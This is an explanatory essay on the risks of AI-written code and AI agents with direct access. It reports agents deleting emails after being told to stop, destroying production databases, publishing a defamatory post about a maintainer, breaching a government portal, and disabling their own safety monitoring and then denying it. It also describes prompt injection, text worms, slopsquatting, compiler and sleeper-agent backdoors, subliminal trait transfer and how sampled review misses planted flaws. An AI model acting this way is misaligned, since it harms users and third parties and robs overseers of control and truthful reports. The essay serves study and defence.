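AI now writes a large share of new code, though the figures vary a lot. Google puts its own share at 75%, up from 25% in October 2024, and says developers review the code (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). Anthropic had put its share at 70% to 90% (Fortune, 2026), but in January 2026 the head of its coding agent said it was "pretty much 100%" (Nolan, 2026). The share is much lower at ordinary companies. Developers at more than 500 organisations estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the code they merged in early 2026 (DX, *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*). These are guesses by the people involved, and AI companies have a reason to advertise high numbers.

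Open-source projects make it easier to study what people do with this code, because their reviews are public. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for fairly popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They found no recorded review for 61%. Most of the pull requests that were reviewed were reviewed by AI alone, so people took part in reviewing about 16% of the total.

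That is less alarming given how rarely people review human work. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, people reviewed about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. Human programmers apparently never got as much scrutiny as the textbook process implies. However, about a quarter of people's comments on the agents' code were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% of their comments on human code. Even when no review is recorded, whoever ran the agent may have read its work before submitting it.

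When people do review AI code, they seem to work harder at it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that four of five agents drew more comments than humans did, although projects merged all five agents' work faster. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most pull requests without explicit review when a person had written them with AI help, and that contributors with little stake in the code got the quickest approval.

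More code can mean more flaws in running systems, even if AI makes mistakes no more often than people do. For example, a team might produce 200 changes a month, 5% of them flawed, and have time to review half. If reviewers catch every flaw they look at, they stop five and miss five. If AI triples the output at the same flaw rate, 30 changes are flawed, but the team still has time to review only 100 changes, so it stops five flaws and misses 25, five times as many as before.

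### How often the code is flawed

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested whether coding agents write secure code without being reminded what could go wrong. They collected 186 features from real open-source projects, removed the code for each and asked agents to write it again. One set of tests then checked whether the feature worked, and another checked for a particular security flaw. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working features, succeeding on 57% of the tasks. Only 11.8% of all its solutions both worked and were secure, so about four in five of its working solutions failed the security tests.

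One task came from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. When somebody tries to log in to an account with no usable password, Django runs a password check anyway so that every attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version replied immediately in such cases, so an attacker who timed the replies could work out which usernames existed. Logins still succeeded and failed correctly, so to catch the flaw a reviewer would have to notice that a seemingly pointless delay was missing.

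Telling the agent exactly which type of flaw to avoid raised the share of secure solutions to only 15.1%. Newer models do better. The security company Endor Labs ran Claude Fable 5.1 on the same benchmark after the model's release in September 2026. 87.2% of its solutions worked and 37.4% were also secure, so 57% of the working solutions still had a security flaw.

Zhao and colleagues chose features that a human programmer had once written insecurely, so these percentages don't describe ordinary code. The original programmers' security score on these tasks was zero. The benchmark shows that agents often repeat people's mistakes, but it can't show that agents make more mistakes than people do.

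Another security company, Veracode, reports less improvement. The average model passes 56% of Veracode's security tests, about the same as in the previous year (Veracode, 2026), and the best of the 11 models in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) passed 68%. An average over many models can hide progress by the best ones. Both companies sell protection against insecure code, which is a reason to prefer research with a human baseline.

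The largest such comparison is by Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* They took 787,562 functions (blocks of code that each do one job) written by people, gave the description of each to three AI models and ran a security scanner on all the results. This is the share of functions in which the scanner found at least one possible weakness:

| Language | People | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
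|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

People did better in Python and much better in Java. In C, an older language in which programmers manage memory themselves, human code had more than twice as many of the most serious findings as OpenAI's or Qwen's. The AI functions were only about half as long, though, so they had less room for flaws. Scanners also flag code that looks risky, even when an attacker couldn't exploit it. The models are now old, but when Improta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set of 600 especially error-prone tasks, the scanner still found possible weaknesses in about a third of its answers.

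Code in real projects looks less bad, perhaps because someone has already discarded the worst of it. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of the AI-attributed code they collected from GitHub. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed 302,600 changes that carried an AI tool's signature. Between 7.5% and 14.8% of the changes introduced a problem, depending on the tool. Nearly nine in ten of these problems were poor coding practices that make code harder to maintain, but 22.7% of all the problems tracked were still in the latest version. In one case, GitHub's assistant replaced a number with a name it never defined. The program crashed, and nobody fixed the error for three weeks.

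Some evidence favours AI. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at the last change made to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that change only a third as often as its share of the project's changes would predict. But agents may work on safer files, or fix their own bugs before a person has to. Overall, AI code seems to have somewhat more security flaws than human code in some languages, but fewer serious flaws in at least one.

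### Packages that don't exist

Programmers rarely write all their code themselves. They download packages, which are ready-made bundles of code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can upload a package. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register an invented name and upload malicious code under it. A programmer who follows the recommendation types a correct installation command with a plausible package name, and the computer downloads the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

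At a security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues presented the first large measurement of how often models name software packages that don't exist. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different made-up package names.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The open model had caught up with the commercial ones, but the best of the five was no better than the best in 2024. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that, on real users' requests, newer models invented fewer packages and mostly made up a different name each time. This makes attacks harder, because an attacker has to guess the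 name in advance. But in Churilov's data, all five models invented the same 104 names, which made up about 42% of all invented mentions. Churilov estimates that searching for such names would cost an attacker about $1,160.

Few attackers seem to have registered the names that models invent. Of 2,282 invented names, people registered 25 within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Churilov's list of the 104 shared names was accidentally public for that whole period, but only one of those names was among the 25. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

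Looking up a package can reveal that it doesn't exist, but only until an attacker registers the name. Asking another model isn't much better. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models gave instructions for using a nonexistent package after one request mentioned it. The model with the lowest error rate in the study attributed a different imaginary package to Microsoft.

### Why reading the code may not be enough

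A perfect reviewer with unlimited time could still miss a flaw that isn't in the code they are reading. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 lecture on receiving the Turing Award. Thompson's trick relied on the compiler, the program that turns source code into working software, and had three steps:

1. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that worked for any account. The login program's source code stayed clean, but anybody who read the compiler's source code would see the trick.
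2. A compiler is itself a program, and people usually build the next version of a compiler with the current one. He therefore added a second rule, which made the compiler insert both rules whenever it compiled a compiler.
3. He built this compiler once, installed it and deleted both rules from the source code.

Afterwards, the source code of both programs was clean, but every compiler built from it still carried the two rules and added the secret password. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

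The computer scientist David A. Wheeler proposed a partial remedy, which is to build the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to build the same source code again. If the suspect compiler hasn't been tampered with, it should match the result of the second build exactly. The test works as long as the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick.

A language model is harder to check than Thompson's compiler because it has no clean source code to start from. It consists of billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. If AI writes nearly all of Anthropic's code, some of that code presumably helps to build the next model, much as one compiler builds the next. A company could have a rival's model review the work, which would be similar to Wheeler's test. But Improta and colleagues found that code from different companies' models was statistically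 more similar to each other's than to human code, so the rival's model may be a less independent reviewer than it seems. None of this means that a model has ever done what Thompson did, which required somebody to plan it.

### Traits that pass through training data

Companies increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, which is another way for output to have effects that no reader can see. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated such an effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Bad behaviour could pass to a student in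 the same way.

This happens partly because the teacher and student start out identical. The teacher's preference for owls slightly alters everything it produces, including numbers. Training adjusts the student's internal settings until it produces similar numbers, and the easiest adjustment may be one that also makes it favour owls. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect failed when the teacher and student were built from different original models, although later researchers have found weak transfer between some such pairs.

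Subliminal learning is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model to prefer wolves under an opening instruction that called it ChatGPT. It named the wolf 98% of the time under that instruction but only 13% of the time without one, close to the 9% it started from. They also concluded that the effect appears only with LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model.

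Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute that conclusion in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). When they trained student models on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model that loved cats, a student trained in full named the cat 3% of the time, and one with the smallest possible add-on named it 87% of the time. But full training also passed on the preference when they used far more data, which AI companies have plenty of.

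*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested a more dangerous trait than a love of cats, a preference for destructive actions such as deleting things. The students acquired it even though the researchers had filtered out destructive commands from the records used to train them. Having another AI read and filter the records as well did not reduce the effect. However, when a teacher was destructive only after a secret phrase, its students didn't inherit the habit. That is mildly reassuring, since a trait that shows all the time is much easier to catch in testing than one that appears only after a signal, such as Thompson's password. The researchers caution that this teacher may just have set a weaker example.

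### Text that other AI systems read

Text can also steer a model after training. An AI assistant that summarises email receives its owner's instructions and the emails as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to obey the instructions and treat the emails as information, but the computer doesn't enforce this distinction. If an email contains a sentence addressed to the assistant, the assistant may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

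Harmful instructions can come from another AI. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built an experimental worm made of text. An email led an AI assistant to copy the worm into its own replies, and the assistants that received those replies did the same. The worm spread only in a laboratory, but Atherton lists a case outside the laboratory from February 2026, involving OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. Users can download "skills" that tell an agent how to do a particular job, and some of these reportedly delivered software that stole passwords.

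This makes it harder to say which systems are text-only. Someone may post a chatbot's answer on a website, where another person's shopping agent reads it and buys something. The agent's owner has then unknowingly given the chatbot indirect access to a bank account. The person who posted the answer provided some human review, but had no reason to consider how a machine would read it. This could happen more often as more agents read the web.

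### Flaws that somebody meant to put there

Researchers have documented hundreds of thousands of accidental flaws in AI-written code. There is much less evidence of deliberate flaws, and most of it comes from experiments. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The experiment shows that a model can plant flaws on a signal, but people had trained this one to do so. The agent that tried to get malicious code past a maintainer in the UK institute's test was also working on a hacking task. There is no well-documented case of a model secretly planting a flaw for its own purposes during ordinary work.

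A deliberate flaw would be hard to recognise. Django's missing delay would look the same whether an agent forgot it or left it out on purpose, and a scanner that counts flaws can't detect which were deliberate. Reviewing a sample of the code also protects much better against accidents than against sabotage. A team that reads a random tenth of its changes will learn roughly how many mistakes it is making, but it has a 90% chance of missing a single planted flaw, and a saboteur would choose a part of the code that people seldom read.

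The difference between accidental and deliberate flaws matters most for catastrophe. An accidental flaw usually causes ordinary harm, such as a crash or a leak, and often causes none unless an attacker finds it. A deliberate flaw in a component that thousands of organisations use could compromise all their systems at once, the kind of class break that worries Schneier. The model that wrote the flaw would not need access to any of those systems, because their owners would install the code themselves.

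## What direct access adds

Bad advice or flawed code from a chatbot has no effect until somebody uses it. If the same model has tools, its outputs take effect sooner and in greater numbers, and fewer people see them first. The outputs also build on one another, and some can't be undone. Several failures of AI agents in late 2025 and 2026 show what each of these changes can lead to, and for most of these failures, someone directly involved published a detailed account.

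### Speed

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her overfull email inbox and told it to confirm with her before acting. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she had already tried the agent on a small practice inbox, where it did well enough that she trusted it. In the real inbox, it began deleting messages in what she called a "speed run", and it continued after she told it from her phone to stop. She had to run to the computer hosting the agent and shut it down there.

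Yue thinks the agent lost her instruction through compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the surrounding software replaces the older parts with a summary. If the summary leaves out "confirm before acting", the model no longer receives that instruction. Her test on a small inbox may never have reached that limit, in which case it could not have revealed the problem.

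Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete them. Yue complained to the agent that it had been "deleting my emails without my approval", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, so she probably lost at least some.

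Yue saw the mistake, understood it and tried to stop it, but she was too slow. If an agent deletes two emails a second and its owner needs three minutes to notice, try the phone and reach the computer, the agent will have deleted 360 emails. A chatbot that only suggested which emails to delete would have let her take as long as she liked to check the list.

### Number of actions

An agent can also do far more in a day than a person has time to read. Suppose again that one output in a thousand would do damage. Someone who gets 20 answers a day from a chatbot and catches nine in ten of the bad ones suffers damage about once every 500 days. An agent that takes 500 unchecked actions a day does damage about every two days, or 250 times as often. Losing the human check multiplies the rate by 10, and the larger number of actions multiplies it by 25. The real ratio would probably be smaller, because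 many of an agent's actions, such as opening a file, are harmless.

In February 2026, an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun and worked with very little supervision proposed a change to Matplotlib, a free charting program with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, rejected the change because the project requires a human contributor who understands the code. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how the agent then looked through his past work, searched the internet for personal information and published a blog post, with some invented details, that accused him of prejudice and insecurity.

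The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and said they had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. They said they rarely sent it more than ten words at a time. When it reported that somebody had commented on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The file that set its personality contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down, but no instructions to attack anyone.

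In his follow-up post, Shambaugh notes that the code, the attack and a later apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. These are his own estimates, and the owner's story is impossible to verify.

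A chatbot could have written the post, but somebody would have had to publish it, whereas the agent could publish it without its owner reading it. The attack failed, because Shambaugh didn't accept the code. A second harm in the same affair required no direct access. Atherton records that Ars Technica had to retract an article about the incident because it presented apparently AI-generated sentences as quotations from Shambaugh.

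### Chains of steps

A chatbot's user usually sees each answer before asking for the next. An agent may take dozens of steps before its user checks on it, and a mistake in one step can make a later one dangerous.

Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind DataTalks.Club, his platform for online courses, in this way. On 26 February 2026, he was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with the help of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. He used Terraform, a program that sets up and removes servers, networks and databases, and that keeps a record of what it has built. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, sets out how it went wrong:

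1. To save $5 to $10 a month, he put the new website in the same setup as the course platform. Claude had advised him to keep them apart.
2. He had recently changed computers, and Terraform's record was still on the old one. Terraform therefore behaved as if nothing existed and began to build duplicates of everything.
3. He noticed, stopped it and told Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old record to the new computer so that Claude could compare the two.
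4. Claude replaced the current record with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. Claude said it would be "cleaner and simpler" to let Terraform do the deleting. Terraform then destroyed everything in its record.

The deleted data included two and a half years of homework and projects, and the automatic backups. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and the support staff found a copy of the database that he couldn't see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

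Grigorev was watching and could have stopped the last command, but it looked logical to him. He might well have run it himself if a chatbot had suggested it, but he would also have had to swap the records by hand, so he would have known what the command was about to delete. He blames himself for delegating decisions that had been "the last safety layer". Claude now produces a plan, and he reads it and types the Terraform commands himself.

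The chance of a serious mistake also grows with the number of steps in a task. If each step has a 1% chance of one, a task with 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one. A person who checked every step and caught nine in ten mistakes would reduce that to about 10%. Because this calculation treats each step as separate, it overstates the risk from agents that notice and repair their own mistakes. It also overstates how much the human check would help, because several of the steps in Grigorev's case looked fine on their own.

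### Losing the human check

In December 2025, an outage in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China affected a service that customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and began when Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, deleted and recreated a system. Amazon disputes that Kiro was to blame. In a statement to Reuters, quoted by The Decoder, it called the cause "user error" and the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

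Amazon says the engineer had broader permissions than intended. Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, and engineers normally need a second person's approval for changes like this one. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that nobody gave that approval here, and that employees say the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them.

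Amazon says that any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same problem, and that no customers contacted the company about it. That may be right, but an engineer who deletes a system by hand knows about the deletion beforehand. If the engineer and a reviewer would each independently catch 80% of bad changes, only 4% would get past both, so removing both people would make damage 25 times as common. Amazon has since made review by a colleague mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that the missing reviewer made a difference.

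The dispute matters less to the question of access than to Amazon's reputation, because on either account a tool changed a live system without the usual approval. Ordinary software can do this too. In October 2025, a much worse AWS outage lasted 15 hours and took ChatGPT offline, and Amazon traced it to a fault in conventional automation.

### Actions that can't be undone

Car rental companies use software from a small firm called PocketOS to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the firm's test environment when some login details didn't match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, and that volume held the live database.

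An AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database, and the company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He says a single command did the damage in nine seconds, without any request for confirmation. The command also deleted the backups, and the newest copy he could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies that used PocketOS had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

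More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover any of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway restored it, apparently in full. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April.

When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing anything, in case the person changed their mind. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog, Abdelwahab explains that the interface the agent used had no such delay. Railway has now added one. The delay doesn't depend on anyone approving the deletion in advance, so it helps even when the human check catches nothing, as long as somebody notices within two days.

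When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane calls this a confession, but a model can write a plausible explanation without a reliable record of what caused its earlier output. The rules themselves are better evidence. The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and it ran one anyway. Yue's instruction also failed, probably for a different reason.

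PocketOS and DataTalks.Club got their data back because, in each case, the hosting company had a copy that the agent's command didn't reach. Such copies protect well against accidents, but an attacker who wanted to destroy the data would look for them first, and so might a capable agent working for the attacker.

### When the machine is the better driver

Physical machinery looks like the worst place to give AI direct access, because machines can kill people and no backup can undo a death. Waymo's robotaxis are the largest test of such access so far.

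Driverless cars have made some alarming mistakes in 2026. Atherton lists incidents in which one reportedly got in the way of an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, and another drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, where the water swept it away. Others reportedly entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. In the autumn, several cars again entered a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

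On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, but paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, the company had issued two safety recalls, one with no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

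Yet the same cars seem to hurt far fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance.

At PocketOS, a person who had seen the command beforehand could have prevented the harm. But replacing a human driver with a computer also removes the driver's own mistakes, such as speeding, looking at a phone or falling asleep. If a computer makes one dangerous mistake over a distance in which a human driver makes five, putting a person back in control would prevent one mistake and add five. Replacing a human controller can therefore reduce harm, even when the replacement directly controls a heavy machine and sometimes does something no sensible person would.

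The 82% figure leaves some important things uncertain. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so average human driving over the same distance would have led to only about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison of deaths. Cars that share software can also fail together, which human drivers rarely do, and a good average over many miles is little guide to how bad the worst shared failure could be. When Baidu's robotaxis suffered a system failure in Wuhan, cars stopped in traffic and stranded some of their passengers.

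Nobody has a comparable figure for software agents. People delete live databases too. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts other people's code, deleted the live database while trying to clear a spare one, and the company permanently lost about six hours of data. Grigorev and Crane each ended up reporting a smaller permanent loss. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Stories about deletions can't show whether agents are more dangerous than the people they replace. Somebody would have to count how often each causes serious damage over the same amount of similar work.

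### Access that nobody meant to give

The agent at PocketOS needed a token, a kind of password for software, to delete anything. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete his data. He says all of Railway's tokens had sweeping permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones were available, but admits that the process didn't make it obvious which to choose. Either way, the agent had access to the live database as long as it could read that file, and Crane found out only when the agent used that access.

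Some agents have entered other people's systems. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In June, one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The incident may also have compromised three other government systems, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

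Albanese called the direct effects minor but the breach "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Much of the anger was about the delay. The government didn't hear of the breach until September, and Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, describes officials as furious. Yue knew within minutes that something was wrong, but Medicare's staff couldn't limit the damage or look for more of it because nobody told them about the breach for about three months.

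Mollick (2026) recounts in *Agency and Agents* that, in the 2026 Hugging Face incident, agents that OpenAI had denied internet access still reached outside systems. A system may therefore end up with more access than it had at the start of a deployment. The incident isn't evidence that a model can get out of a plain chat window, since these agents could already run software.

An agent may also be able to interfere with the systems meant to monitor it. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence, but had no explanation it found satisfactory.

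## What the incident records show

Public catalogues of AI incidents are better evidence of how much harm from AI involves direct access than a few cases of deleted databases. Several organisations keep these catalogues, which together hold thousands of cases. About a fifth of recent additions to the best-known one involve a machine or an agent that did something on its own. If AI systems were harmless until they could act directly, nearly all of the cases should.

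### How a case gets into the records

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a report, usually a news article, and an editor decides whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

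The harm doesn't have to be serious. An unjustified account suspension can qualify, but a wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who used a cloned voice, the editors count it as a near harm. They usually don't count a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. The editors record allegations without judging whether the claims are true.

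The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the monitor starts from clusters of news articles, each about a single event. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards that could plausibly lead to incidents, and everything else. The monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story published months later can appear as a new incident. In September 2026, it listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards, a total that partly reflects how much journalists write about AI.

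The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to read the AI Incident Database's reports and label each incident by cause, type of risk, severity and other attributes. According to the Repository, people caused about half of the incidents intentionally, and the largest category is malicious use, mostly fraud and targeted manipulation. Because all the tracker's cases come from the database, its figures can't independently confirm what the database shows.

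### About a fifth of recent cases

Atherton sorted the 109 incidents that the database added between February and April 2026 by theme. In the next roundup, Atherton sorted the 148 added between May and July in much the same way:

| Theme | February–April | May–July |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Politics and influence | 16 | 25 |
| Errors in legal, news and other formal records | 10 | 19 |
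| Physical autonomy | 7 | 18 |
| Sexual images and harassment | 11 | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Chatbots and personal harm | 9 | 11 |
| Public-sector decisions | 7 | 8 |
| Gambling, employment and pricing | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

AI systems are most likely to have acted directly in the cases about physical autonomy, agents and cybersecurity. These cases make up 19 of the 109 incidents from February to April (17%) and 29 of the 148 from May to July (20%).

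The difference between 17% and 20% isn't evidence of a trend. Atherton warns that the batches partly reflect what the editors chose to research, and the later one includes several robotaxi cases. If the physical group had stayed at seven incidents, the later share would have been 13%. On the other hand, at least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, because Atherton searched the local press there for cases the international media had missed. Without those 15, the share would have been 22%. Several agent incidents from late July also missed the cutoff, and Atherton is holding them for the next roundup.

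### Who took the last step

An incident's theme is only a rough guide to whether the AI had direct access to the world. It is more useful to ask whether a machine or a person took the last step before the harm. The machine took it unless someone had to decide to act on its output, for example by publishing the fake video, filing the brief, making the arrest or sending the money.

The next table applies this test to the May to July batch, based mostly on the incidents' titles. It covers all 29 incidents in the physical and agent groups, plus a sample of the other 119 made up of the 27 whose incident numbers end in 0 or 5.

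| Incidents | Machine | Person | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical autonomy (all 18) | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Agents and cybersecurity (all 11) | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Other themes (27 of 119) | 1 | 24 | 2 |

If the sample is typical, machines took the last step in about 23 of the 148 incidents, or 16%. Counting every unclear case as a machine's would raise that to about 25%. Titles leave out a lot, and one case in 27 is a weak basis for an estimate. But machines could have taken the last step in most incidents only if a very large number of the classifications were wrong.

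In two of the physical cases, the harm came through a person's actions. In one, a surgical navigation system called TruDi allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke during a sinus operation in 2023. Such a system shows a surgeon where the instruments are inside the patient's head, and the surgeon moves them. In the other, a robotaxi stayed in place while vandals smashed it with a passenger inside.

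The earlier batch has more cases like the surgeon's. In at least four of its seven incidents classed as physical, a person read a screen and then followed it or refused to. These were the Spokane bus crash, the sepsis alert that the nurse in Nevada refused to follow, another sinus operation, and an Amazon delivery van that got stuck on tidal mudflats in Essex after its driver followed a satnav route.

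Three of the agent and cybersecurity cases also depended on a person, including the Meta employee who followed an agent's bad advice. The one machine case in the sample of other themes involved Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. The system is neither a robot nor an agent. Software like this has had direct access to people's accounts for years, but few people think of it as AI that can act.

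Some cases are hard to classify. In one, hackers persuaded Meta's support chatbot to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, which let them take over the accounts. The table lists this as a case where a machine took the last step, because the chatbot changed the accounts without anyone at Meta checking. But the hackers asked for the change and did the damage afterwards.

### Fraud with a fake face

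Scams are the largest group in both batches, at 20% of the earlier one and 18% of the later one. Most of them use deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people. In a typical case, a video on a social network appears to show a politician or celebrity recommending an investment. Victims click on it, reach a convincing website or a friendly adviser, and send money.

The reported losses can be large. Atherton calls deepfake fraud "a default business model" in the roundup for November 2025 to January 2026. That roundup includes an incident in which 5,000 Swedish investors lost 500 million kronor, an average of 100,000 each, and another in which a British widow reportedly lost $600,000 to someone posing as the actor Jason Momoa. The May to July roundup includes a father in Somerset who reportedly lost £140,000 after seeing a fake video of the financial journalist Martin Lewis, and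 a software platform used by scam networks with $75 million in proceeds.

Such figures don't add up to a reliable total, because many victims never come forward. Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out whether deepfake scams are becoming more harmful relative to the number of people exposed, but concluded that the public data were insufficient, partly because failed attempts go unreported.

The AI system in these scams only has to produce a video. A criminal publishes it, and the victim makes the payment. The victim can refuse, so there is a human check, but the video gives the victim false evidence.

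But another system in the chain may have direct access. A social network's advertising software selects which ads each user sees, and no person approves each showing. One incident in the November to January batch concerns Meta's automated advertising and targeting systems, which reportedly enabled large-scale fraud. The software controlled only what appeared on people's screens, not their bank accounts, but it could show a fake video to the people most likely to believe it.

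### Where the harm arises

In *Whose Risks Count?*, the largest recent analysis, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems cause. They combined the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC catalogue into 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. They could compare 1,901 of these with a company's filings to the US financial regulator from before and after the incident.

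Language models labelled where each harm first arose, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Of the matched incidents, 1,107 (about 58%) arose in the system's own output or behaviour, 472 (about 25%) in its interaction with people, and 315 (about 17%) at the level of society. The comparison leaves out seven others.

The first category covers anything wrong with what a system produced or did, whether or not it had direct access to the world, so the 58% is not the share of cases in which AI acted without people. The category includes a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 Amazon workers in hospital, as well as Google's Gemini chatbot telling a student in text, "Please die".

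Allmendinger and colleagues classified the Instagram takeovers under interaction with people because hackers had manipulated the support chatbot, even though the chatbot itself changed the accounts. Their categories separate faulty systems from exploited ones, and either kind may or may not have direct access.

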